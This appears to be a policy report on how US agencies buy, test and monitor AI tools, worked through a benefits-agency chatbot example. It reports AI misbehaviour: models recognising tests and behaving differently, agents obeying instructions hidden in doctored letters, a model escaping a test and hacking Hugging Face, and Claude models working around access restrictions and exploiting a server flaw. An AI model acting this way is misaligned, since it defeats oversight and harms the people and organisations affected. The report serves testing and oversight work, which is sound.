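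Agencies often buy a model through a reseller or inside another company's product. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to VA and gets its AI from a larger provider on click-through terms it can't negotiate. Under the March draft, the small company would have been responsible for the provider's compliance with every term of the clause.

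Vendors attacked this idea through the summer. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, said that expecting it to answer for models it doesn't control was "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption." It urged GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no independent authority to make one for the whole government. Nvidia, by contrast, said the terms would fall on publishers of open models who might never handle government data (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

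Trade groups made similar complaints. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement is an association of firms that sell commercial products to agencies. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), it argued that contractors can answer only for what they control and can't force a model's developer to disclose its intermediate steps. The Professional Services Council, or PSC (2026), welcomed the June draft's narrower license and protection for contractors' intellectual property but still considered the terms for open-weight developers unworkable.

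GSA conceded much of this. The clause now passes down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and the main contractor must use best efforts to vet them. When another company retires a model, the contractor must notify the agency within five business days and use best efforts to provide the replacement once it is available. Zava gave the current example of Anthropic, which told developers on September 30 that it would retire one of its models on November 30. A reseller that used its full five business days would have left an agency 54 days to prepare. That is enough time, but the agency would have it because of Anthropic's notice period rather than the clause.

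The vendors were right that a reseller can't control how someone else's model behaves. But excusing the reseller doesn't give the agency a claim on the developer, so nobody may be obliged to explain a change to the agency. OMB had acknowledged in M-26-04 that the information available through a reseller depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. For a high-impact use, the practical answer is to buy from the developer, or from a reseller whose contract with the developer already secures notice of a replacement model and access to it. Civil society groups were mostly relieved by the final text. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called it "a significant improvement" on the drafts, but warned that officials could still use its accuracy language to pressure vendors politically.

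### What the White House accord could add

The voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with AI companies on September 29, 2026, might give buyers information that no contract has secured so far. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

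An outside auditor could be very useful to a chief AI officer with three staff. The auditor might see a developer's test results, training records and past failures, and one good audit could serve every agency that buys the model. Agencies could also report serious faults to the developer's internal safety team, if the developer lets customers contact it.

An audit of internal controls checks whether a company has sound procedures and follows them, so it would not replace the agency's own tests. The companies will also choose and presumably pay their auditors, and must hire them a month before the minimum standards are due.

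It is unclear whether agencies will see the results. The deadlines announced by early December were for forming teams, hiring auditors and setting standards, not for giving reports to federal customers. An agency that wants a report should ask for it in the solicitation, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. Asking later is less likely to work because the vendor could object that the report contains trade secrets. A reseller outside the accord might have no report to provide unless the developer had agreed to share it.

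## Testing a model before it is used

The Office of Management and Budget requires testing before launch for every high-impact use. Suppose the benefits agency's chief AI officer has classified the chat tool as high-impact. The agency then has to test the tool with its own questions before claimants use it, even with an outside auditor's report on the model's developer.

### What the rules demand before launch

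In M-25-21, OMB tells agencies to develop tests and risk-reduction plans that "reflect expected real-world outcomes". Twenty easy questions from the vendor's brochure would not meet that standard, but OMB doesn't set a number of tests or a pass mark, so the agency has to work out how much more testing it needs.

An agency without access to the code, the model or the data must test in some other way, and OMB gives two examples.

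Agency staff can test a tool by sending it questions and recording the answers, which requires little more than an account. They should test the finished tool, with the agency's own instructions and documents loaded.

The agency can also give the vendor test data to run and get the results back. This may suit tests that need thousands of runs, but the vendor then controls the run and has seen the questions. OMB's memorandum encourages agencies to check that vendors aren't training on the test data. The benefits agency could protect itself by keeping the correct answers private, asking for every answer the tool gave instead of a score, and rerunning a random tenth of the questions itself. It should also write new questions for the next round.

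Before launch, the agency must complete an impact assessment as well. OMB requires it to cover seven matters:

1. the purpose of the AI and its expected benefit, compared with the agency's existing process;
2. the quality of the data and the capability of the model;
3. the potential impacts on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and any plans to reduce harm;
4. a schedule for reassessment, and requirements for reassessing after a significant modification;
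5. costs and expected savings;
6. the results of an independent review;
7. the signature of the person accepting the risk.

None of the seven items explicitly requires the number of wrong answers in testing. The second comes closest, but a manager could fill it in with a general description of the model. The chief AI officer can add a line to the agency's form for the failures found and the number of cases tried. Some agencies already have a form. Langevin found that the Labor Department uses one to record potential risks and assign a risk category, while a small criminal justice agency in Washington was still working out its procedures.

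The independent reviewer looks for concerns or gaps in the assessment and doesn't have to query the tool. Under the Biden-era memorandum, as Langevin summarized it, the chief AI officer or an advisory board did this evaluation. Letting any colleague outside the development team do it helps when the officer has championed the tool, but a reviewer with no training in testing may not notice that 20 easy questions prove very little. At the benefits agency, the officer's three staff will probably design the test, so someone else should review it. The statistician who works on unemployment forecasts would be a good choice.

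### A test for the benefits agency

The team should start by listing the ways the tool could fail and how much harm each failure would do. A wrong appeal deadline, for example, is worse than wrong office hours because the person can lose their benefits rather than just waste a trip. Good sources for the list include complaint letters, successful appeals and the questions that phone staff often get wrong.

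Next, the team needs two sets of test cases. The first is a random sample of questions that claimants have asked, which lets the team estimate how often the tool goes wrong overall. Staff write the second set to provoke particular failures. The team has to score the two sets separately, because including deliberately hard questions would distort the overall failure rate.

Before launch, the agency has no chat questions to use as test cases, but it can use phone transcripts and emails. People probably type to a chatbot more briefly than they write to an official, so a small pilot would supply better material. Some of the written cases should include mistakes that claimants make. For example, "Since I have 90 days to appeal, can I wait until August?" tests whether the tool corrects a false assumption or accepts it.

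A claims specialist should write down the right answer to each question before seeing the tool's answer. The plan might look like this:

| Failure | Cases | What counts as failing | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful error on an ordinary question | 775 past questions, drawn at random | An answer that could cost a claimant money or rights | No more than 3 failures |
| False appeal deadline | 300 questions about deadlines | Any deadline except the correct one | No failures |
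| Answering a question meant for a human | 150 questions | An answer instead of a transfer | No failures |
| Following hidden instructions | 60 doctored letters | Any sign that the tool obeyed the letter | No failures |
| Changing the wrong record, if the tool can edit records | 100 requests, run on a copy of the database | Any change beyond the request | No failures |

At two minutes per answer, grading all 1,385 cases once takes about 46 hours. Writing the cases will take much longer, but the agency can reuse them as long as the vendor hasn't seen them.

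A simple program that grades answers by searching for "60 days" would pass one that said "you no longer have 60 days". Another language model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, and often well, but the team should still have people grade a few hundred of the same answers to see how many errors the model misses. For borderline cases, two people should grade separately and then settle their differences.

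The agency should put the pass mark in writing before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a manager under pressure to clear a backlog may argue for accepting four failures when the limit should have been three. The manager should agree to the mark because she will be responsible for accepting the risk of using the model. The chief AI officer can require this written agreement as part of the review process.

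A manager could fairly object that the agency doesn't hold people to such a standard. If phone staff give the wrong deadline in one call out of 50, a tool that does so in one chat out of 200 would help claimants. OMB's requirement to compare the AI with the existing process supports this objection. But mistakes by phone staff vary from clerk to clerk, while a model may give the same wrong answer to everyone who words a question in a certain way. The agency could therefore accept a somewhat higher rate of scattered errors than of errors that affect the same group of claimants.

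### What a clean result proves

A tool that fails occasionally can easily pass 300 tests in a row by luck, so passing them all doesn't show that a tool never fails.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

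| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Bad answers this allows in 40,000 | Grading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 4,000 | 1 hour |
| 300 | About 1% | 400 | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 40 | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 4 | 1,000 hours |

The bound is the highest plausible failure rate. A tool that passed 300 tests may well fail much less than 1% of the time, but the agency couldn't know that from those tests. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times the work, so three people can reach 0.1% in about a week but can't realistically reach 0.01% by hand.

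A pass mark of zero failures is simple but can reject good tools. A tool that gets one answer in 1,000 wrong would fail a 300-question test with that pass mark about 26% of the time. A longer test can allow a few failures and still support the same upper bound on the failure rate. With three failures in *n* questions, the upper bound is about 7.75/*n*, or about 1% for 775 questions. The same tool would fail that test less than 1% of the time, which is why the plan for ordinary questions uses 775 cases.

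All of this assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what claimants will ask, the tests are independent of one another, the graders catch every bad answer, and the tool stays the same after launch. Each of these assumptions can easily be wrong.

**Unrepresentative questions.** Suppose 2% of claimants' questions, or 800 a month, concern appeal deadlines. A random sample of 300 questions would include about six of them. If the tool gave a false deadline in answer to half of all deadline questions, there would still be about a 5% chance that the sample showed no false deadlines. That chance would be much higher if the sample came from a source where deadlines rarely come up. The plan therefore includes a separate set of 300 deadline questions. If the tool answers all of them correctly, and they resemble claimants' real questions, the agency can expect no more than about eight false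 deadlines a month.

**Repeated questions.** Asking 30 questions ten times each produces 300 answers, but they aren't independent, because a model that gets a question wrong once is more likely to get it wrong again. If the errors depend entirely on the question, the 300 answers amount to only 30 tests, and the bound on the error rate is about 10%.

If graders miss one bad answer in five, 300 tests with no errors found provide only as much evidence as 240 perfectly graded ones. The upper bound on the error rate then rises to 1.25%, or up to 500 bad answers a month.

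**Deliberate attacks.** An attacker chooses letters deliberately and can reuse one that works. Suppose each doctored letter has a 1% chance of fooling the tool, a rate that 300 tests without a failure can't rule out. Someone who tries 300 different letters then has a 95% chance that at least one works, and can copy it for any number of claimants. The agency shouldn't turn its 60 doctored letters into a failure rate, because they can reveal a weakness but can't show that there isn't one. It is safer to assume that some letter will eventually work and to limit what the tool can see and change.

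The count also restarts when the vendor changes the model. Bill English, chief information officer and chief AI officer at GSA's inspector general's office, said yearly assessments are no longer enough for systems that can change significantly within weeks or months (Bordoloi, 2026, *Federal Agencies Need Continuous AI Oversight, GSA AI Chief Says*). He also thought AI agents were too immature to make complex decisions without human oversight.

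### What tests miss

A test that asks each question only once can miss inconsistent answers. Suppose the tool gives the right deadline nine times out of ten. It will probably pass a test that asks once, but if 100 claimants ask, about ten will get the wrong date. The chance of seeing at least one wrong date is about 41% if the team asks five times and about 88% if it asks 20 times. The team can't practically ask every question 20 times, but it can do so for the few where an error would do the most harm.

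Models seem to perform worse when they receive information over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. They gave each model either a complete request in one message or the same information spread over several. Average performance was 39% lower in the longer conversations. The models lost some ability, but their reliability changed more, and the gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same task more than doubled. The users were simulated and the tasks were mostly technical, so performance might drop less in a benefits chat. Still, claimants often mention a crucial date only after several messages, and a test that uses only complete questions would miss the errors that follow.

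Newer models make fewer errors overall, but they aren't necessarily much more consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on two sets of tasks for AI agents. It measured consistency across runs separately from accuracy, and found that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The work was done in early 2026, and later models may be more consistent. An agency can check its own model by asking it the same questions several times and comparing the answers.

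A model may also behave better in a test than in real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and people scored 0.92. Models can therefore often recognize a test, but the study didn't establish that they behave differently when they do.

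Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found evidence that some models behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, gave models chances to break rules secretly or withhold information. The models did so less often when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it didn't. The researchers also manipulated that reasoning directly, which provided evidence that it affected the models' behavior. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described models that distinguish tests from real use as increasingly common.

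Whether the model recognizes the test probably matters little for the false deadline, because a model that has the wrong rule will get the deadline wrong either way. It matters more for an agent with permission to change records, which might keep strictly to its task in a test and take shortcuts in real use. The team can make its tests harder to recognize by using real claimants' wording, including spelling mistakes, and by avoiding records with names like "Test Person 17". The team can't be sure this works, which is one reason to keep sampling answers after launch.

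Asking a model how it would handle a case isn't enough either. Scale AI gave about 30 leading models 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad ends. Even when a model flagged a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered anyway, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Similarly, if the benefits agency only asks its tool which questions should go to a human, the tool might identify them all correctly and still answer them itself.

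### What NIST's testing center offers

The three staff can run the test described above, but they can't examine a model for every kind of dangerous behavior. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has more expertise. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and the administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

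Scale built its chemistry test with the center, which chose the subject. The models got about half of the questions right on average, and the best got about two thirds. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company kept the test's data private so that models would not have seen it before. An agency that handles hazardous chemicals might find the results useful, but they don't show whether a model gets appeal deadlines right.

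Chief AI officers can't count on getting the center's other results. In June 2026, administration officials told the center to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources. Members of Congress started asking in August why the center wasn't publishing. It was still not publishing in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

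The center also has little money and no settled leadership. Its annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked by the White House to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring more money. The lack of published reports is a more immediate problem for an agency buying a model, because the officer must rely mainly on the vendor's own account.

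In July 2026, NIST started a separate program, the AI Technology Evaluation, which provides exclusive data for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). NIST is unlikely to write questions about one agency's appeals rule, so the benefits agency would still need its own.

### USAi and GSA's safety teams

GSA offers the most practical help. Its USAi platform, launched in August 2025, gives agencies access to models from several companies. FedScoop reported that GSA runs three evaluations on a model before adding it to the platform. One tests safety, such as whether the model produces hate speech, another tests how well it answers questions, and the third is red-teaming, or adversarial testing.

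These checks help rule out a bad model, but they are too general to show how a model behaves with the benefits agency's documents and instructions. If the agency bought its chat tool directly from a vendor, GSA may also have tested a different version.

The platform's console may be more valuable to a chief AI officer than GSA's own checks. According to the trade magazine FedTech (2025), agencies can use the console to compare models on standard performance and safety tests and to create custom tests for their own uses. The benefits agency could run its 300 deadline questions on several models before buying anything. It is less clear whether agencies also receive GSA's red-teaming findings. An officer should ask for them, especially since a GSA official told FedScoop that the platform's safety teams welcome input from agencies.

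USAi was free for its first year, but agencies now pay a platform fee plus usage costs, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). Ryan Palmer, GSA's architecture lead for AI, said that GSA handles "most of the boring work", meaning procurement and testing, so that other agencies can "rapidly turn the key". That is a reasonable offer for staff who want help drafting emails, but it could mislead a manager planning a high-impact use into thinking that GSA has already done the test that OMB requires of her agency.

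The testing may improve with help from NIST's center, which signed an agreement with GSA in March 2026 to support USAi's evaluation needs (NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*). The trade outlet ExecutiveGov reported that the center would supply measurement frameworks, guidelines for testing before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterward. MeriTalk, another trade outlet, reported that the center would also choose and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing. Tools built into a platform can reach chief AI officers even if the center publishes no reports. But with a $10 million budget and several departures, the center may struggle to deliver them.

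GSA's AI safety team, which is separate from the USAi teams, mainly serves GSA itself. According to GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan*, the team reviews the agency's proposed uses, identifies risks and conducts internal audits under GSA's governance board. GSA's chief AI officer can so get a technical opinion from colleagues in the same agency. The benefits agency's officer isn't entitled to that team's help, but could set up a similar arrangement. By October 2026, GSA had also assigned an "SI Oversight Committee" to take in new use cases and develop a rubric for their risks.

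### The classified review of frontier models

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a voluntary federal review of the most advanced models before their release. Participating developers let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before giving them to selected outside partners.

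The review covers what a model could do in a cyberattack. A small group of national security officials builds a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the director both sets and applies the standard, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It suggested bringing in federally funded research centers, which don't depend on developers for money.

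The White House finished the framework for the review by its August 1 deadline but wouldn't disclose the contents, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The tests and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself isn't, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

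The published terms give chief AI officers no right to the results. They subject developers' access arrangements to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. An officer with a security clearance might learn something informally, but couldn't put it in a public summary or explain it to a claims manager who has no clearance.

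There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, including that attackers could learn from them what to try. Withholding a short warning from civilian agencies about to buy the model is harder to justify. For example, if the NSA found that a model readily helps with intrusions, an agency planning to give it access to claims records could, if warned, limit the model's permissions without seeing the test questions.

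Even full access to the results wouldn't answer the benefits agency's question, because a model that can't help carry out a cyberattack can still wrongly tell a claimant she has 90 days.

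## Monitoring a model in use

Before launch, the benefits agency tested the chat tool on questions whose correct answers a claims specialist had already written down. After launch, the tool answers 40,000 questions a month that have no prepared answers to check against, and the agency has to notice when it gets one wrong.

### What the monitoring duty requires

The Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-21 makes monitoring one of seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. Under section 4(b)(iii), agencies must use "testing and periodic human review", "where feasible", to look for harm to the AI's performance and security, including harm that may violate privacy or civil rights law. They must design the monitoring to detect "unforeseen circumstances, changes to an AI system after deployment", and changes in the data or in how people use the tool. They must also mitigate the problems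 they find.

OMB does not set a monitoring frequency, a sample size or an error rate that would require action. The phrase "where feasible" qualifies only the sentence on testing and review, so an agency short of staff could use it to justify reading very little. The next sentence, on what the monitoring must be able to detect, has no such exception, so even that agency needs some way to notice that its vendor has changed the model.

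In M-25-21, OMB put the reassessment schedule in the impact assessment and made "ongoing monitoring" a separate duty. It also told large agencies to plan for "continuous monitoring" in their AI strategies. The memorandum therefore only partly supports Langevin's table comparing the Biden and Trump rules, which describes a move "from continuous monitoring to periodic reassessment". Langevin is more accurate elsewhere in the same article, writing that both memoranda require ongoing monitoring and that the new one goes into less detail. Still, the table may turn out to describe what agencies do. An office that reads 50 answers every January can say that it reviews the tool periodically, and the chief AI officer can't cite a number in M-25-21 to show that 50 is too few.

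For AI that isn't high-impact, OMB merely encourages agencies to keep testing what they buy, where practicable.

Monitoring involves six steps, and different people often control the data for each.

| Step | Who usually holds the data | A common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The vendor, except for changes to the agency's own databases | The log omits the model version |
| Sampling | Whoever can search the log | The sample misses a rare fault |
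| Grading | The program office, or the vendor if its model does the grading | The grader makes the same mistake as the tool |
| Alerts | The vendor's or the agency's technical staff | Staff start ignoring false alarms |
| Investigation | The vendor, the program office and the information office each hold part | The vendor has already replaced the model |
| Report to the chief AI officer | The program manager | The manager waits until the problem is fixed |

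### Recording prompts, outputs and actions

A useful log entry for the chat tool contains the question, the answer, the time, the model version, the agency's standing instructions and any document the tool retrieved. If the tool wrongly tells a claimant she has 90 days to appeal, the retrieved document shows whether the model misstated the current rule or accurately repeated an old one that someone forgot to delete. The agency can fix the second problem quickly without calling the vendor.

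The vendor's servers generate nearly all of this log data. The agency should copy the log to its own systems every day, because the vendor may keep it only briefly and the contract will eventually end. Claimants type their medical and financial details into the chat, so a second copy increases the risk of a leak. Replacing names with codes makes a leak less harmful, but the agency still has to keep the key that links codes to names so it can contact people who got a wrong answer.

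### Which AI records agencies must keep

The National Archives, which oversees federal recordkeeping, explained how the law applies to such material in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Fischer (2026), the acting chief records officer, sent out the guidance on August 21 with the *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* and noted that the guidance sets no policy on AI governance or security.

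Using an AI platform doesn't by itself create a federal record. Whether something is a record depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it in a decision, sharing it or saving it in an agency system. Prompts and outputs are likely to be records if the agency saves them in its own systems and uses them for official business. Audit trails, which log what users asked and received, are also likely to be records if the agency captures them and uses them for something like an investigation. An audit trail that an employee switches on only to refresh their own memory is probably a personal file. Graham (2026) reported in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* that the Archives saw no "one size fits all" approach.

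The guidance is a poor fit for the benefits agency's chat tool, which answers claimants' questions. All five common uses that the Archives described involve an employee asking for something, such as a summary or a first draft. The agency hasn't necessarily "received" material on an outside platform. But records include what contractors create on an agency's behalf, and a vendor running a public chat service is arguably doing that. Both readings are plausible, and under the first the agency might have no duty to keep the false answer.

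An investigation can make an audit trail a record, but investigations start only after someone suspects a fault, and the vendor may have deleted the log by then. The Archives also allows agencies to destroy "intermediary" records once they have created the next record. If an agency classified case summaries as intermediary, it could delete a summary after deciding the claim and lose the evidence that the summary left out a doctor's letter.

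*Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026) argued that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions insulate their decisions from oversight. That is a fair criticism of the guidance as a standard for accountability, but the guidance is only a legal minimum, and a chief AI officer can ask for more in the monitoring process for high-impact uses. For the chat tool, keeping records for six months would be sensible. A claimant who trusts the 90-day answer might appeal on day 85, get a rejection a few weeks later and complain a month after that, when the answer is more than four months old.

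### How many answers to read

Suppose 0.1% of the chat tool's answers are bad, which is 40 a month. If the team reads *n* answers at random, the chance of finding at least one bad answer is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

With 400 answers a month, the chance of finding at least one bad answer is about 33%, so the team would find nothing wrong in two months out of three. For a 95% chance, the team would have to read about 3,000. Each answer takes perhaps five minutes to check, rather than the two minutes allowed for grading a test, because the reader has to look up the right answer. Checking 3,000 would therefore take 250 hours, more than half of what the officer's three staff can work in a month. If readers overlook one bad answer in five, the time needed rises to about 310 hours.

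Finding one bad answer may not tell the team much either. A sample of 3,000 answers contains three bad ones on average, and if those concern three different subjects, they look like random errors.

If a manager reads 400 of a tool's 40,000 monthly answers and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.75% by the rule of three (3 divided by 400), or 300 bad answers a month. Any monthly report of no errors should therefore include the number of answers people read.

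### Targeted samples and automated grading

The team can do much better by reading the answers most likely to be harmful, or by having another model read every answer first. The figures below are based on a person spending five minutes on each answer they read.

| Method | Answers people read | Hours | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small random sample | 400 | 33 | 33% chance of finding at least one bad answer |
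| Large random sample | 3,000 | 250 | 95% chance of finding at least one |
| Sample of deadline answers only | 80 | 7 | About a 95% chance of finding at least one |
| Model grades all, people check what it flags | 835 | 70 | Finds about 36 of the 40 |

The third row assumes that 800 of the month's answers concern appeal deadlines and that 30 of the 40 bad answers are among them. Nearly 4% of the deadline answers are then wrong, so a small sample of them will probably include a bad one. This greatly reduces how much the team has to read, but only if it guesses the right subject. The targeted sample excludes the other ten bad answers, and even if the team also read 320 answers at random, it would have only about an 8% chance of finding any of those ten. The method for picking out deadline questions also introduces errors. For example, a search for "appeal" misses a claimant who asks how long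 she has to "fight this". The team also can't estimate the tool's overall error rate from the targeted sample, which is the main reason to keep reading some answers at random.

In the last row, the grading model catches 90% of the bad answers but also flags 2% of the good ones. Because most answers are good, that 2% produces about 800 false alarms, or 22 for every real fault it catches. A reader who has dismissed 22 false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real fault too. The workload also rises steeply with the false alarm rate. At 10%, people would have to check about 4,000 flagged answers, which would take 336 hours. That is more staff time than the large random sample requires, although it finds far more bad answers.

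The 90% figure warrants the most suspicion. A grader that relies on the same outdated file as the chat tool will approve every false deadline, and two models from one vendor may well misread the same sentence. Hidden instructions can also mislead the grader, because it reads the same letter. The agency can reduce these risks by using another company's model as the grader and giving it the rules as written by a claims specialist.

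The team also needs to measure what the grader misses. Searching for the four missed answers among some 39,000 that it passed would take more than 20,000 reviews. Planting errors takes much less work. The team could alter 200 good answers so that each is wrong in a known way, mix them in and count how many the grader flags. If it flags 180, its real catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 85% and 93%. The test can't cover kinds of error that the team didn't think of.

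### Alerts

An alert is a rule for when a person should look at something immediately. The most useful alerts for the benefits agency wouldn't require anyone to judge an answer. Suppose the tool normally passes one question in ten to a human, or about 130 a day. That number varies by roughly 20 in either direction by chance. If it falls to 80 on the day after a vendor update, something has changed, and the team can know by the next morning. By counting handovers, the team would have seen that the new model was answering questions it should have passed on, which is very hard to see by reading answers one at a time.

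Someone has to choose the threshold for alerts, and if it's too tight, staff get alerts every public holiday and learn to ignore them. An alert that only compares today with yesterday may also miss a slow decline, so the team should compare each month with the period just after launch.

Some monitors block an action as well as sending an alert. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a classifier that watches in real time for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic built it for its own tests, but an agency could reasonably ask its vendor for something similar on any tool that can change records.

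Claimants are a slower source of warnings. OMB requires agencies to give the public a way to comment on high-impact AI, where appropriate, and to give the people it affects a timely human review. A "was this helpful?" button won't catch a false deadline, because a claimant who is told she has 90 days will probably be pleased with the answer. The appeals office could catch these errors by asking everyone who files late where they got their date. These warnings would come more than two months after the tool's answer, but each would concern a person the tool had harmed.

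### Investigation and reports to the officer

Suppose a reader finds one false deadline. The team first asks the tool the same question 20 times and gets the wrong date six times, so the error wasn't a one-off. The retrieved document is current, which rules out an old file. The team then finds in the log that the model version changed on the third of the month and the false dates began on the fourth. Finally, the team searches for every later answer that mentions 90 days and lists the claimants to write to.

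All of this might take two days with a good log. Without the version field, the team couldn't connect the fault to the update, and without the text of the answers it couldn't find the other claimants. The vendor might also have replaced the model again since then, so that 20 fresh attempts all come out right and the old log is the only evidence that anything went wrong.

The last step is telling the chief AI officer. OMB's M-25-21 is weak here because it doesn't give program offices a deadline for reporting a fault. The manager of claimant services holds the results and has a stake in the tool's success, so she may prefer to get the vendor's fix before mentioning the fault. That is an ordinary way to run an office, but it leaves the managers of other tools that use the same model without a warning.

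The officer can add the missing deadline to the process. Any error that could cause someone to lose money or a legal right should be reported to the officer within a day, even if no one understands it yet. Other errors can go in a monthly report, along with the number of answers read, the number that failed, the handover rate and the model version.

### Why agents are harder to monitor

The agent that merged two claimants' records would probably have told the claimant, truthfully, that it had updated her address. Someone reading only the conversation would have graded it as a success, because the harmful change was in the database.

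The team has to match the conversation, which the vendor usually holds, with the claims system's change log, which the agency's information office usually holds, to see the merge. The two records may show times differently. If the agent works through an employee's account, the change log will show that the employee merged the records. The agency should give every agent its own account before launch, because nobody can separate the agent's actions from the employee's afterward.

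Volume makes this worse. An agent that handles 2,000 requests a month and takes ten actions on each leaves 20,000 actions to check, and each may be proper on its own. For example, merging duplicates is normal, but it shouldn't happen during an address change. Delay also does more harm than it does with a chat tool. A chat tool's wrong answer does harm when someone relies on it, which may be weeks later, while an agent's merge can close a live claim at once.

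When an agent's task is narrow, its actions are easier to check than a written answer, which can be wrong in too many ways to list. An address change, for example, should alter one address in one record, and a simple program can check every action against that rule without sampling or using a model to grade the results. This approach fails for an agent with a broad job such as "resolve the claimant's problem", because nobody can list in advance which changes are legitimate.

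### Human review after staff cuts

Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said at a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He blamed cuts to both staff and contract support. He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back, but only with minimal privileges, a good risk management framework and continuous monitoring of the department's networks and tools.

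Officials from other agencies disagreed or emphasized other measures. Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, favored keeping humans in the loop and compared careless use of AI to giving a child a gun, saying "you are still responsible for the consequences". Bill Watkins of the National Nuclear Security Administration said his agency uses only specific models, so that it can trust their output, and monitors them continuously. Joe Croghan of the National Institutes of Health described building a system now to apply policies to AI tools, before there are too many to control. In July, Bill English of GSA's inspector general's office had urged agencies to move quickly in low-risk areas but take more care where AI directly affects citizens, as Bordoloi reported.

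Whether Rojas is right depends on how much a person has to check. If someone must approve each of the chat tool's answers before it goes out, at five minutes each, the benefits agency needs about 21 full-time staff. It has three, and if it could hire 21, they would be more useful answering the phones. But checking a sample of 80 deadline answers and 320 random ones takes 33 hours a month, which even a depleted office can usually find. Staff cuts are therefore a poor reason not to check a sample.

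Rojas's substitute, watching networks and limiting privileges, also has a gap. It can stop an agent from reaching a database it shouldn't access, but it won't reveal that a chat tool has given someone the wrong deadline, because network monitoring can't distinguish a wrong answer from a correct one. That gap is understandable in a security official's proposal, but a program office that relied on the same controls would miss most bad answers.

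For a few actions, having a person approve each one is still worth the time. If the agent has to ask before merging records, and it does this 40 times a month, the approvals take a little over three hours a month.

### How late developers notice

Two disclosures by Anthropic in 2026 give reason to doubt that a vendor will notice faults before the agency does, even though the vendor has the logs and far more expertise.

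In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, involving six runs, that had affected real organizations. The earliest dated from April. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic looked only after OpenAI disclosed that one of its own models had broken out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The logs had been there for months, but nobody had known what to search for. Reading runs at random would probably have missed all six, because a sample of 3,000 would have had about a 12% chance of including any of them.

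The second disclosure came on October 9. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and judged these cases much less severe than the earlier ones.

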